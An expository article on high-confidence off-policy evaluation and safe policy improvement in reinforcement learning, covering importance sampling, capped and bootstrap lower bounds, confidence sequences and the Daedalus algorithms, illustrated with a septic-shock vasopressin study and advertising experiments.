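# Train, test, then deploy: repeated safety testing of agents trained on logged data

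## Deciding from old records whether to replace a working policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards that follow its actions. The agent usually learns by trial and error. Because errors can do harm in a hospital or a chemical plant, researchers have also developed ways for an agent to learn from records of what another controller, human or machine, did. This produces a new policy, or way of choosing actions, that nobody has tried. Before replacing the existing policy, developers can run a safety test. They train the agent on part of the records, use the rest to compute a cautious estimate of how well the new policy would perform, and switch only if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

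### An example from intensive care

In septic shock, an infection drives a patient's blood pressure dangerously low. Doctors first give norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and often add a second drug, vasopressin, but when to add it is an open question. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, trained an agent to make this decision using the records of 3,608 patients treated at five California hospitals from 2012 to 2023. They divided each hospital stay into as many as 120 one-hour steps. At each step, the agent received the patient's vital signs and laboratory values and chose whether to start vasopressin. When the learned rule was applied to the records of 10,217 patients at other hospitals, it would have started vasopressin in 87% of them, compared with the 31% who got it from their clinicians, and typically sooner,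 while the patient was on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

A randomised trial is the most direct way to find out whether a hospital should adopt such a rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. It compares starting vasopressin once the other drugs reach a fairly low dose with waiting until they reach four times that dose, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. But a trial like this can compare only a few strategies, and patients receive each of them before anyone knows which is better. Hospital records already exist, and analysing them exposes no more patients to an untested strategy. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of statistical guarantees in the field, says that a policy learned from hospital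 data should stay out of use until its developers can certify, with a stated level of confidence, that it improves on current practice.

A few terms make the problem precise. A **policy** is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation, often with probabilities (for a patient in this condition, start vasopressin with probability 0.8). A **trajectory** is the record of one run: the situations met, the actions taken and the rewards received. Here, one hospital stay is one trajectory. The **return** is the total reward of a trajectory,

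r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward that comes 100 hours later still counts for about 37% of its face value. The performance of a policy is its expected return, meaning the average over all the trajectories it could produce.

Everything that follows concerns the return, which includes only what its designers put into it. In the vasopressin study, it combined death in hospital with blood pressure, organ function and other measurements. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to reading such studies, that a death subtracted 20 points while a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. Small gains that recur hour after hour could therefore outweigh a death in the total, so a policy can have a higher return than the doctors and still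 be worse for patients.

The **behaviour policy** is the policy that produced the logged data, here the clinicians' habits. The **candidate policy** is the newly trained policy being tested, and the **baseline** is the performance it has to beat, usually that of the policy now in use. **Offline reinforcement learning** is learning a policy from a stored data set, without acting in the environment. **Off-policy evaluation** uses data gathered by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

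Off-policy evaluation is harder than checking an ordinary prediction model. A developer can score a model that predicts deaths by comparing its predictions with who died. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that a model that decides treatments cannot be checked this way, because the records contain only the outcome of the action that was taken. If a patient went without vasopressin and died, the records do not show whether the drug would have helped.

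### Importance sampling

One way around this is to use only outcomes that really occurred, but weight them differently. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) did this in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* using importance sampling, a classical statistical technique. Trajectories that the candidate would produce more often than the behaviour policy count for more, and those it would produce less often count for less.

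Take a trajectory with two steps. The behaviour policy chose each of the two logged actions with probability 0.5. The candidate would choose the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.9. The ratios are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, and their product, 1.6 × 1.8 = 2.88, is the **importance weight** of the trajectory. If its return was 10, it enters the average as 28.8. In general, with π for the candidate's probabilities and b for those of the behaviour policy, the weight is

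w = π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/b(a₂|s₂) × …,

where aₜ is the action taken at step t and sₜ the situation in which it happened. The estimate of the candidate's performance is the average of w × return over all logged trajectories.

The evaluator can compute the formula without a model of how patients respond to drugs. The full probability of a trajectory does depend on that response, because it multiplies the chance of each action by the chance of each situation that follows. But a given dose affects a patient in the same way whichever policy chose it, so the chances of the situations that follow are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio.

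Listing every case helps show why the average comes out right. Suppose the possible actions at each of the two steps are A and B, and the behaviour policy chooses between them by a fair coin toss each time. The candidate chooses A with probability 0.8 at the first step and 0.9 at the second. The returns are invented.

| Actions | Chance under behaviour policy | Chance under candidate | Weight | Return | Weight × return |
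|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.88 | 10 | 28.80 |
| A, B | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 4 | 1.28 |
| B, A | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 6 | 4.32 |
| B, B | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.00 |

The coin-tossing policy earns 5 on average. The candidate would earn 0.72 × 10 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.18 × 6 = 8.6. With all four rows equally common in the log, the last column also averages 8.6, because each weight replaces the behaviour policy's chance of producing the trajectory with the candidate's (0.25 × 2.88 = 0.72). This makes the estimate unbiased, which means that it may be too high or too low on one data set, but the errors average out to zero over many data sets.

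Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, require that the behaviour policy have some chance of taking any action the candidate might take in the same situation. If the behaviour policy in this example had always chosen B at the second step, the log would contain no trajectory that ends in A, which is where nearly all of the candidate's return comes from. The weighted average would then tend to 0.32 instead of 8.6, and collecting more records of the same kind would not help. When returns are never negative, as in this example, violating the requirement at least makes the estimate too low. **Coverage** is how well the logged data include the situations and actions that the candidate would produce.

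Calculating the weights also requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. A computer that picks advertisements can log them. Doctors don't write down that they had a 30% chance of ordering a drug, so an evaluator has to estimate the probability from the records. Bastani and colleagues note that this is sound only if no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Several such factors are plausible in the vasopressin study. Murray and colleagues list the choice of antibiotics, the results of bacterial cultures and whether doctors had brought the source of the infection under control. If patients whose infection was already under control tended to get vasopressin early, early use of the drug would look more beneficial than it was.

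Kalimouttou and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, which divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of trajectories. This introduces some bias in small samples, but Precup and colleagues describe it as often faster and more stable in practice, since a very large weight appears in the denominator as well as the numerator.

### Lower confidence bounds

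An estimate that is right on average over many data sets can still be far off on the one data set available. The importance weights multiply along each trajectory, so ten steps at a ratio of 1.8 give a weight of about 357, and a few such trajectories can dominate the estimate.

In the vasopressin study, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested the learned rule on the records of 628 patients from the California hospitals who were excluded from training. They estimated that the rule would earn 15 points more than the clinicians had, with a 95% confidence interval from −48 to 129. The estimate alone would favor switching to the new rule, but the data were also compatible with the rule being much worse. On all the validation records together, including those from other hospitals, the estimate was 31, with an interval from 15 to 52.

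Only the lower end of the interval matters for this decision, because a candidate that turns out much better than expected is not a problem. A **lower confidence bound** is a number computed from data that exceeds the true value with probability at most δ, the **risk level**, which the user picks. With δ = 0.05, the bound would be too high in at most 5% of many repetitions with fresh data. (The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval corresponds to a δ of roughly 0.025.) A smaller δ lowers the bound, and more data let it rise towards the estimate.

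A candidate policy passes the **safety test** if the lower confidence bound on its performance, computed from data kept out of training, reaches the baseline. A **false pass** occurs when a policy passes although its true performance is below the baseline, and δ is the probability of a false pass that the user accepts in one test. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) leaves both the baseline and δ to the user, who knows how much risk is reasonable for the application. A failed test is much less informative, because the candidate may be bad, or it may be excellent with too few records to prove it. Judged by the lower end of its interval, the same vasopressin rule would fail against the clinicians on the 628 California patients but pass on the combined records.

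### Why the test needs separate data

Computing the bound from the same records used for training is a problem, because training searches through many policies and keeps the one with the best score on those records. A policy's score depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, so the chosen policy is likely to have had more than its share of luck.

If twenty policies are all slightly worse than the baseline and each has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the errors are independent. Real training algorithms compare far more than twenty policies. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. The standard remedy is to select the candidate on one part of the data and evaluate it on an untouched part, so that the luck that helped it win selection doesn't affect its evaluation.

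*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting the data leaves less for each task, so the confidence interval gets wider and the selection may miss the best option. Splitting also does not make every evaluation method reliable. Bastani and colleagues simulated the real problem of assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work, but designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. They then applied a published evaluation method that uses a predictive model to fill in unobserved outcomes. The estimated gains were around 60%, which is within the 22% to 75% range of published estimates for the real problem.

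Their analysis shows that such phantom gains can persist even when the evaluator fits a second model on separate data. A model that is accurate overall can still be wrong in a consistent direction where there are few records, and the search for a good policy tends to favour those cases. A second model of the same type can make the same mistakes there. After seeing the critique, one of the groups behind the refugee work produced new estimates that don't depend on a predictive model, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these do establish real improvements. Importance sampling on held-out data avoids the problem if the behaviour policy's probabilities are known and coverage is adequate.

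### The loop

Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, pose the practical question with everyday cases. Somebody trades stocks for you, or a hand-coded controller runs a chemical plant, and you have a learned policy that might do better. When do you switch? They answer that it depends on what it costs to keep the present controller running, on your appetite for risk and on how confident you are in the new policy. Radi Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, set out the procedure in four steps:

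1. Get a set of trajectories from the existing controller.
2. Train a candidate policy on one part of them.
3. Test the candidate on the other part, by computing a lower confidence bound on its performance and comparing it with the baseline.
4. Deploy the candidate if it passes. Otherwise return to step 1 for more data.

Kalimouttou and colleagues in effect went through the first three steps once. They left the fourth to others, calling for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

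When the loop runs on its own, a round in which no candidate passes ends in **no solution found**. The existing policy stays in use and generates the records for the next attempt. Old trajectories can still be used for training, but the test needs new ones every round. If a developer kept adjusting candidates until one passed on the same held-out records, they would be selecting on those records too, and the winner's curse would return.

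## A lower bound on the return of an untried policy (2015)

The third step of the loop needs a lower confidence bound on the performance of a policy that nobody has run. When Thomas and colleagues wrote *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, the usual methods for sequences of decisions estimated this performance without showing how far off the estimate might be. They started from the weighted returns of importance sampling, whose expected value is the candidate policy's performance, so they needed a lower bound on the mean of those returns. Most statistical methods for bounding a mean work badly here because most of the weighted returns are close to zero and a few are enormous.

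### Hoeffding's inequality

The simplest tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent numbers that all lie between 0 and b. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true mean ≥ sample mean − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose 1,000 returns between 0 and 1 average 0.6, and the user accepts δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3, so the margin is √(3/2000), or about 0.039, and the lower bound is about 0.561. A policy with this record would pass against a baseline of 0.55 but fail against one of 0.58.

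This margin applies when the policy itself produced the returns. For an untried candidate, the importance weights multiply the returns and widen their range. If the range grows from 1 to 10, the margin grows tenfold to 0.387 and the bound falls to about 0.213, even if the average is still 0.6. Because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, getting the bound back to 0.561 takes 100 times the data, or 100,000 trajectories.

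Hoeffding's inequality is this pessimistic because it uses nothing about the data except their mean and possible range. A log whose largest weighted return was 3 therefore gets the same margin as a log with many weighted returns of 10.

A range of 10 is also very small. One of the tests in the 2015 paper was mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain the speed to climb another. In a simplified version with 20 steps, the candidate was at most about three times as likely as the behaviour policy to take any given action. Multiplying a ratio of nearly 3 over 20 steps gives a weight of over a billion, but the largest weighted return in 100,000 simulated trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

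### Capping the weighted returns

An inequality that Maurer and Pontil proved in 2009, known as an empirical Bernstein bound, also takes account of how spread out the data are. With V for the sample variance,

true mean ≥ sample mean − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range b is now divided by roughly n instead of √n, so its effect shrinks much faster as n grows. If the standard deviation is 1 in the example with a range of 10, the two margins are about 0.086 each and the bound is about 0.43, twice what Hoeffding's inequality gives. But if b is over a billion, dividing it by 100,000 still leaves a margin too large to be useful.

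Thomas and colleagues got rid of b with a simple observation. Choose a cap c, and replace every weighted return above c with c itself. This can only lower the mean. Any number that is a valid lower bound on the capped mean is therefore also a valid lower bound on the original mean, which is the candidate's performance. The capped values all lie between 0 and c, so they can go into the empirical Bernstein formula with c in place of b:

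performance ≥ capped mean − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where V is now the variance of the capped values. Nobody needs to know how large a weighted return could conceivably get.

The argument requires that no weighted return is negative, because the cap doesn't limit large negative values. If rewards can be negative, the evaluator first uses known lower and upper limits on the return to shift and rescale the returns to between 0 and 1. The evaluator also needs independent trajectories and the behaviour policy's probabilities. Gaps in coverage only loosen the bound, because they lower the estimate.

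The full theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory. This matters when a log comes from several policies and the weights from one period run much higher than those from another, as could happen if a company had changed its advertising rules twice. In practice the authors used a single cap.

A high cap c brings back the range problem, while a low one cuts off returns that the candidate would really earn. On the mountain-car data, the best cap was around 100, where the last term of the formula lowers the bound by only about 0.009.

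The theorem holds only if the cap is chosen without looking at the data used to compute the bound. An evaluator who tried many caps on the same records and kept the one with the highest bound would run into the winner's curse again. Thomas and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the trajectories, used them to predict which cap would give the highest bound on the other 95%, and computed the bound from that 95%. They called this scheme ad hoc. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis finished later that year, Thomas (2015) set aside 20% in the basic version of the method, reasoning that this wastes at most that share of the data.

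Bottou and colleagues had independently published a similar method in 2013, also with advertising in mind. They used the fifth-largest importance weight in the log as their cutoff and counted every trajectory with a larger weight as zero. Because the cutoff depends on the same data as the bound, their guarantee is only approximate. In Thomas's experiments on a small grid world, the exact method gave higher bounds every time, even with the same form of importance sampling, although an approximate guarantee might be expected to allow a higher bound.

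### What the bounds gave on mountain car

The 2015 paper compares four bounds on the same 100,000 trajectories, all at 95% confidence. The sample mean, again, was 0.191.

| Method | What the margin depends on | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Capped empirical Bernstein | the chosen cap | 0.154 |
| Anderson | the values observed | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein, uncapped | largest possible value, divided by about n | −129,703 |
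| Hoeffding | largest possible value, divided by √n | −5,831,000 |

Performance on this scale cannot be below 0, so the last two bounds carry no information at all.

Anderson's 1969 bound also needs no upper limit. It is based on a result about how far a sample's distribution can differ from the true one. In effect, it replaces the largest values in the sample with zeros, and the fraction it replaces is √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 100,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, that is 0.43%, or about 430 trajectories. Zeroing those 430 lowers the mean from 0.191 to 0.055. They must therefore have supplied about 70% of the estimate, so a log of 100,000 runs can contain much less evidence about a new policy than its size suggests.

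The table covers one candidate on one toy problem, so the gap between 0.154 and 0.055 is weak evidence on its own. Thomas repeated the comparison on a grid world, mountain car and an advertising problem, with 100 trials for each setting. The capped bound was the highest of the exact bounds in almost every case. Anderson's was higher only when there were few trajectories, and both were then too loose to be of much use.

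### The advertising test

Adobe sells software that decides which advertisement a visitor to a website sees. Thomas and colleagues used records from the website of a Fortune 50 company to build a simulator of its visitors. The agent received 31 numbers describing a visitor and chose between two classes of advertisement, up to 20 times per visitor. A click earned a reward of 1. When the agent chose at random, only about 0.38% of its choices led to a click, so most trajectories contained no reward.

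The existing policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the candidate about 0.086, an improvement of roughly 12%. These figures come from running both policies in the simulator a million times, which a company cannot do with an untried policy on real customers. Data from 2 million trajectories of the existing policy gave a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the candidate. The candidate passed because this bound exceeds 0.0765, but the paper notes that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. Another 3 million trajectories raised the bound to 0.0803. Deploying the candidate in the simulator for a million trajectories and adding those records raised it to about 0.081 (the paper prints 0.81, evidently a typo).

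Two million trajectories is a lot for a hospital but not for this website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The number needed also varies greatly with the problem. In a later version of the test, with data from another company and at most 10 choices per visitor, Thomas needed only 100,000 trajectories to show an improvement with 95% confidence. Shorter trajectories and a refined form of importance sampling both helped.

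The evaluator can also fix a threshold and use the same formula to compute the confidence that the candidate policy's return exceeds it, instead of fixing δ and computing a bound. Plotting this confidence for every threshold shows a manager the possible losses as well as the possible gains. The points on the curve do not all hold at once with the stated confidence, so the confidence for a given threshold is valid only if that threshold was chosen before seeing the plot.

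Thomas also warns about a common misreading. The 95% in a 95% lower bound describes how reliable the method is over many data sets. A researcher who computes a 95% lower bound of 0.8 would therefore be wrong to tell an executive that the new policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95, because the policy's performance is a fixed number that either reaches 0.8 or does not.

### Approximate bounds: the t-test and the bootstrap

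The capped bound holds for any distribution of non-negative weighted returns, which makes it conservative. In a companion paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues compared it with two standard methods that give tighter bounds under stronger assumptions.

Student's t-test treats the sample mean as if it followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The bound is

sample mean − t × s / √n,

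where s is the standard deviation of the sample and t is about 1.65 for δ = 0.05 and a large n. For 1,000 values with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives 0.548, compared with 0.43 from the empirical Bernstein bound and 0.213 from Hoeffding's inequality when the range is 10. The range does not appear in the formula. The justification is the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent values becomes approximately normal as n grows. With very skewed data, it can take a very large n.

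The bootstrap estimates from the sample how much its mean would vary across fresh samples. The evaluator draws n values at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, and records their mean. After 2,000 repetitions, the spread of the recorded means approximates that variation, and a value near their 5th percentile serves as the lower bound. The version in the companion paper, known as BCa, also corrects for bias and skew.

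To compare the error rates, the authors drew samples from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution with a long upper tail, with a true mean of 100. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often each bound was wrongly above 100, over 100,000 trials. The capped bound was never above 100, the t-test's error rate was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones, and the bootstrap's stayed around 5% throughout. When Thomas reran the simulation with a million trials and samples as small as 5, the bootstrap's error rate was above 5%, though still close to it for most sample sizes.

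The t-test is cautious here because the data has a long upper tail. A sample that overestimates the mean usually does so because it contains some unusually large values, which also increase the standard deviation and so lower the bound. The bootstrap's skew correction removes much of this accidental protection.

The authors chose the gamma distribution because its tail resembles that of weighted returns, but the resemblance is loose. Among 100,000 draws from this distribution, the largest would typically be about seven times the mean. In the mountain-car data, the largest value was more than 1,600 times the mean. The simulation is therefore decent evidence about moderately skewed data but weak evidence about the cases where importance sampling is least reliable.

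In the grid-world experiments in Thomas's thesis, the bootstrap combined with a form of weighted importance sampling gave the tightest bounds of all. But when the candidate was worse than the behaviour policy and there were few trajectories, the bounds were too high far more often than 5% of the time. This is because the estimate starts out reflecting the behaviour policy and moves towards the candidate's true performance only with more data. With one trajectory, for example, the weight cancels out of the weighted average and leaves the plain return from the behaviour policy.

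Thomas considers this tolerable because a bound that actually reflects the behaviour policy's performance will seldom exceed that performance, and so will seldom make a worse candidate look like an improvement. This defence works if the baseline is the performance of the policy now in use, but if the user sets a lower threshold, such as a minimum acceptable level of service, a bad candidate could pass because its bound reflects the behaviour policy's performance instead of its own.

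### Safe and semi-safe algorithms

Thomas and colleagues call a learning algorithm **safe** if the probability that it returns a policy below the user's threshold is at most δ. The only assumption they allow is that the chances of each next state and reward depend on the current state and action, and do not change over time. The guarantee must also hold for any setting of the algorithm's other parameters. An algorithm is **semi-safe** if it would be safe except that it also makes a false but reasonable assumption, such as that the sample mean is exactly normal. Their algorithm is safe with the capped bound and semi-safe with the t-test or the bootstrap.

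The main argument for accepting the weaker guarantee is that it requires less data. On mountain car, the algorithm with the capped bound never changed the policy with 50 trajectories but could improve it with 900. The bootstrap version needed the fewest trajectories of the three. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) makes the same argument for robotics, where each trajectory means running a physical machine and the exact bound needs too much data to be practical.

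The companion paper also points out that even the exact guarantee assumes the environment stays the same. Advertisers often retrain their policies every day because customers' behaviour keeps changing, which violates this assumption. If the assumption is already false, treating the mean of many thousands of returns as normally distributed may be a minor additional error. The observed error rates were also well below the 5% allowed. None of the methods produced a false pass in the grid-world or advertising experiments, and on mountain car the rate was below 0.6% for all of them.

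These are good reasons to use a semi-safe method for choosing advertisements, but they are less convincing for a small hospital data set. Medical researchers routinely rely on the bootstrap, as the paper notes, but they rarely average numbers where one is 1,600 times the mean. An approximate bound is most tempting when data are scarce, which is also when the approximation is least reliable. The semi-safe definition does not limit how far the true error rate may exceed δ.

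### Bounds that allow repeated looks

The bounds so far hold for a sample size fixed in advance, but an evaluator whose candidate narrowly fails will want to collect more records and check again. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas explain in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) that recomputing an ordinary confidence interval on the larger sample invalidates its guarantee, because each new check is another chance of error. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the evaluator can check after every record and stop at any time.

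Their construction works like a series of bets. To test whether the candidate's average reward could be as low as 0.5, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and bets that it is higher. After each record, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ × (weighted reward − 0.5),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen before seeing the record. With λ = 1, a weighted reward of 0 halves the money and a weighted reward of 2 multiplies it by 2.5. If the true average is 0.5, the bets are fair, and a theorem known as Ville's inequality says that the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the evaluator can reject 0.5 with δ = 0.05. The lower bound is the lowest value that the evaluator has not yet rejected.

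In this simple form, the bet doesn't need an upper limit on the weights, for much the same reason that capping works. The gambler can lose at most half the money on one record, and a very large weight can only produce a very large win.

Karampatziakis and colleagues used the method for "gated deployment". The existing policy keeps running and producing records until the lower bound on the candidate's advantage rises above zero, at which point the candidate replaces it. They tried this on handwritten digit recognition, where the candidate was better by about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. With δ = 0.01, the candidate passed after 657 records. An ordinary A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed only 440, but half of those came from the untested candidate. If the candidate had been worse, gated deployment would have exposed no users to it, compared with 220 in the A/B test.

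*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to logs from a behaviour policy that is still learning. It also illustrates why bounds should depend on the observed spread and not on the largest possible weight. Suppose a trial gives a new treatment to one patient in five, except in a small high-risk group, where only one in a thousand gets it. Nearly all treated patients then have a weight of 5, but the largest possible weight is 1,000, and a bound that scales with that maximum would be far too wide.

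Waudby-Smith and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with the first intervals for this problem that are valid at any sample size without a known maximum weight. In their simulations, a betting interval for a fixed sample size was considerably tighter than the 2015 bound, though they say the comparison is not comprehensive. So part of the 2015 bound's looseness came from the inequality it used, and can be reduced without giving up the exact guarantee. They say that whether to give up the guarantee for an even tighter interval "comes down to philosophical preference".

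Both papers concern contextual bandits, problems in which each decision does not affect the situations that follow, such as choosing one advertisement for one visitor. Treating a patient over 120 hours is not a problem of this kind. The betting argument needs only non-negative values with the right mean, so an evaluator could treat a whole trajectory as one bet. But the weights would still multiply along the trajectory, and the gambler would lose a little on most bets while waiting for a rare large win.

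Recent work continues both lines. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still presents the capped bound as the way to get high confidence from importance sampling, and calls it "a safety certificate, not a symmetric standard error". It also describes a 2024 method that smooths large weights with a logarithm instead of capping them, with bounds that are valid for both evaluating and selecting a policy. In the other line of work, *PERRY* (2025) proposes two ways to build confidence intervals from a mixture of real and synthetic data, and *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the bootstrap for problems small enough to list every situation in a table. Long sequences of decisions remain difficult because the standard analysis of importance sampling, as given in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*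 (2025), still needs a limit on the product of the weights, which exceeded a billion after 20 steps of mountain car.

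## A held-out safety test and the first repeated loop (2015)

A developer can use a lower confidence bound to judge a candidate policy, but must first find one. The policy with the highest estimated return may be a poor choice, because its weighted returns can vary too much for it to pass the safety test. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues combined the search and the test in one algorithm, then ran it repeatedly on a growing log.

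The user supplies logged trajectories, a baseline and a risk level δ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Use the training set to search for a single candidate policy.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the baseline. Otherwise return "no solution found".

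### Why test only one candidate

In preliminary experiments for the 2015 thesis, Thomas used all the records for both the search and the test. This gave each step more data, but the rate of false passes was much too high.

This is the winner's curse again, and two candidates are enough to cause it. Suppose both are below the baseline and δ is 0.05. Each test gives a false pass on at most 5% of possible data sets, but the algorithm makes an error if either candidate passes. If the two tests give false passes on different data sets, the algorithm can be wrong on 10% of all possible data sets, or 2δ. The error rate would stay at 5% only if both tests gave false passes on the same data sets, which the user can't count on.

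With a separate test set, only one policy reaches the test, so the guarantee holds however bad the search is. A bad search ends in "no solution found" more often.

Most of the data go to the test because a larger test set gives a tighter bound. The exact split is a rule of thumb, and Thomas lists it among the choices that other researchers might improve.

### A search that predicts the test result

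Any offline reinforcement learning method could supply the candidate policy, but Thomas and colleagues designed a search that takes the coming test into account. For each policy it considers, the search uses the training set to predict the policy's performance and the lower bound the test would produce. The predicted bound combines the mean and spread of the weighted returns in the training set with the number of trajectories in the test set.

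A policy whose predicted bound reaches the baseline gets its predicted performance as its score. Any other policy gets its predicted bound. Suppose there are 200 training trajectories and 800 test trajectories, the baseline is 0.5, and the test uses the t-test bound with δ = 0.05. With invented numbers for two policies, the scores are:

| Policy | Predicted performance | Standard deviation of weighted returns | Predicted bound | Score |
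|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.60 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The search ranks B above A, although A looks better on average, because A would probably fail the safety test. If the search had used the training set's size instead of the test set's, B's predicted bound would have been 0.48, and the search would have predicted that B would fail too.

This works well when data are plentiful. With few trajectories, the search tends to overfit and choose a policy that appears to perform extremely well and pass easily, but then fails on the test set. Overfitting wastes the test, since a candidate with lower estimated performance might have passed, but it doesn't make the algorithm unsafe.

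### Mixing with the initial policy

To limit overfitting, Thomas and colleagues keep the candidate close to the initial policy. They search only among mixtures, in which the probability of each action is

α × (new policy's probability) + (1 − α) × (initial policy's probability),

where α is between 0 and 1. If the initial policy takes an action with probability 0.4 and α is 0.5, the mixture's probability for that action must lie between 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the new policy is.

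Mixing also limits the importance weights. If the initial policy produced the log, the ratio for that action is at most 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, compared with 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 without mixing. Over ten such steps, the largest possible weight falls from about 9,500 to about 270.

A small α prevents large mistakes but also rules out large improvements. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation. It divides the training set into as many as 20 parts. For each candidate α, it uses all but one part to search for a policy, scores that policy on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. It keeps the α with the best total score. The algorithm doesn't use the test set to choose α, so the guarantee is unaffected.

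Cross-validation helps most when data are scarce. In a grid-world experiment in the thesis, the algorithm with the bootstrap bound did slightly worse with cross-validation than without it once there were 700 trajectories. Thomas attributes this to cross-validation sometimes restricting the search when overfitting was no longer a problem.

### Daedalus

The four-step algorithm changes a policy at most once. Thomas and colleagues built a repeated version and named it Daedalus, after the mythological inventor who urged his son Icarus to be careful. Daedalus keeps a list of accepted policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, and repeats the following steps:

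1. Choose the policy on the list with the highest predicted performance.
2. Run it for a fixed number of trajectories, and add one fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. Search for a candidate on the training set and test it on the test set.
4. If the candidate passes and its predicted performance is higher than that of every policy on the list, add it to the list and empty the test set.

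The user decides how many trajectories to collect per round. For the advertising experiments in the thesis, Thomas used 25,000, about a week of data for a small company.

A policy's own trajectories are more informative about similar policies than the initial policy's are, so each accepted policy makes the next improvement easier to evaluate. With 200 mountain-car trajectories and either of the two approximate bounds, a single update reached a performance of about 0.6, while the repeated version reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

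The guarantee applies to each round separately, so over k rounds the chance of at least one false pass can be as high as kδ. Thomas noted this in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (2017), correcting the 2δ printed in the paper.

### Daedalus2 and reused test data

Emptying the test set after every accepted policy throws away most of the data collected so far. Daedalus2 is a variant that keeps the old test data, so its test set grows every round. But the test data can then influence the choice of a candidate that is later tested on the same data.

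Suppose the first test set happens to contain several lucky trajectories in which the car accelerated early. A candidate that favours early acceleration passes, and the algorithm runs it. The next training set contains many trajectories with early acceleration, so the second candidate is likely to favour it as well. Daedalus would test the second candidate only on trajectories recorded after it accepted the first. Daedalus2 would also use the first test set, where the same lucky trajectories raise the second candidate's estimated performance. The weighted returns from that set are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased estimates of the second candidate's performance.

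Daedalus2 also uses the test data, along with the training data, to predict which accepted policy is best. This adds another small dependence.

Thomas and colleagues recommend Daedalus2, although their theoretical guarantee covers only Daedalus. They argue that the influence is weak because it passes mainly through one yes-or-no result per round, which affects the next candidate only by changing which policy collects the data. They expected the exact bound to be so conservative that its safety margin would far exceed the added error. Daedalus2 with the exact bound remains safe in the strict sense until the first change of policy, because the initial policy has produced all the data up to that point.

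*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (2020) presents an algorithm for environments that change over time, and it reuses test data in the same way. It calls the resulting dependence "a subtle source of error" but reports that in experiments this error could be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a fixed environment. This result is a reasonable argument for accepting reuse in changing environments, but it doesn't bound the error in general.

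### Fixed and rising baselines

In the experiments, the baseline stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance. Thomas and colleagues consider this suitable for convincing a user to let an algorithm adjust a policy that has so far been fixed. However, Daedalus could then replace a very good policy with a mediocre one that still beats the initial policy. Daedalus switches policies only if it predicts an improvement over the current one, but that prediction has no confidence bound.

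The user can instead raise the baseline after each update. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) does this for a driving agent. The candidate's bootstrap lower bound must exceed the current policy's estimated performance. If it does, the candidate becomes the current policy for the next round.

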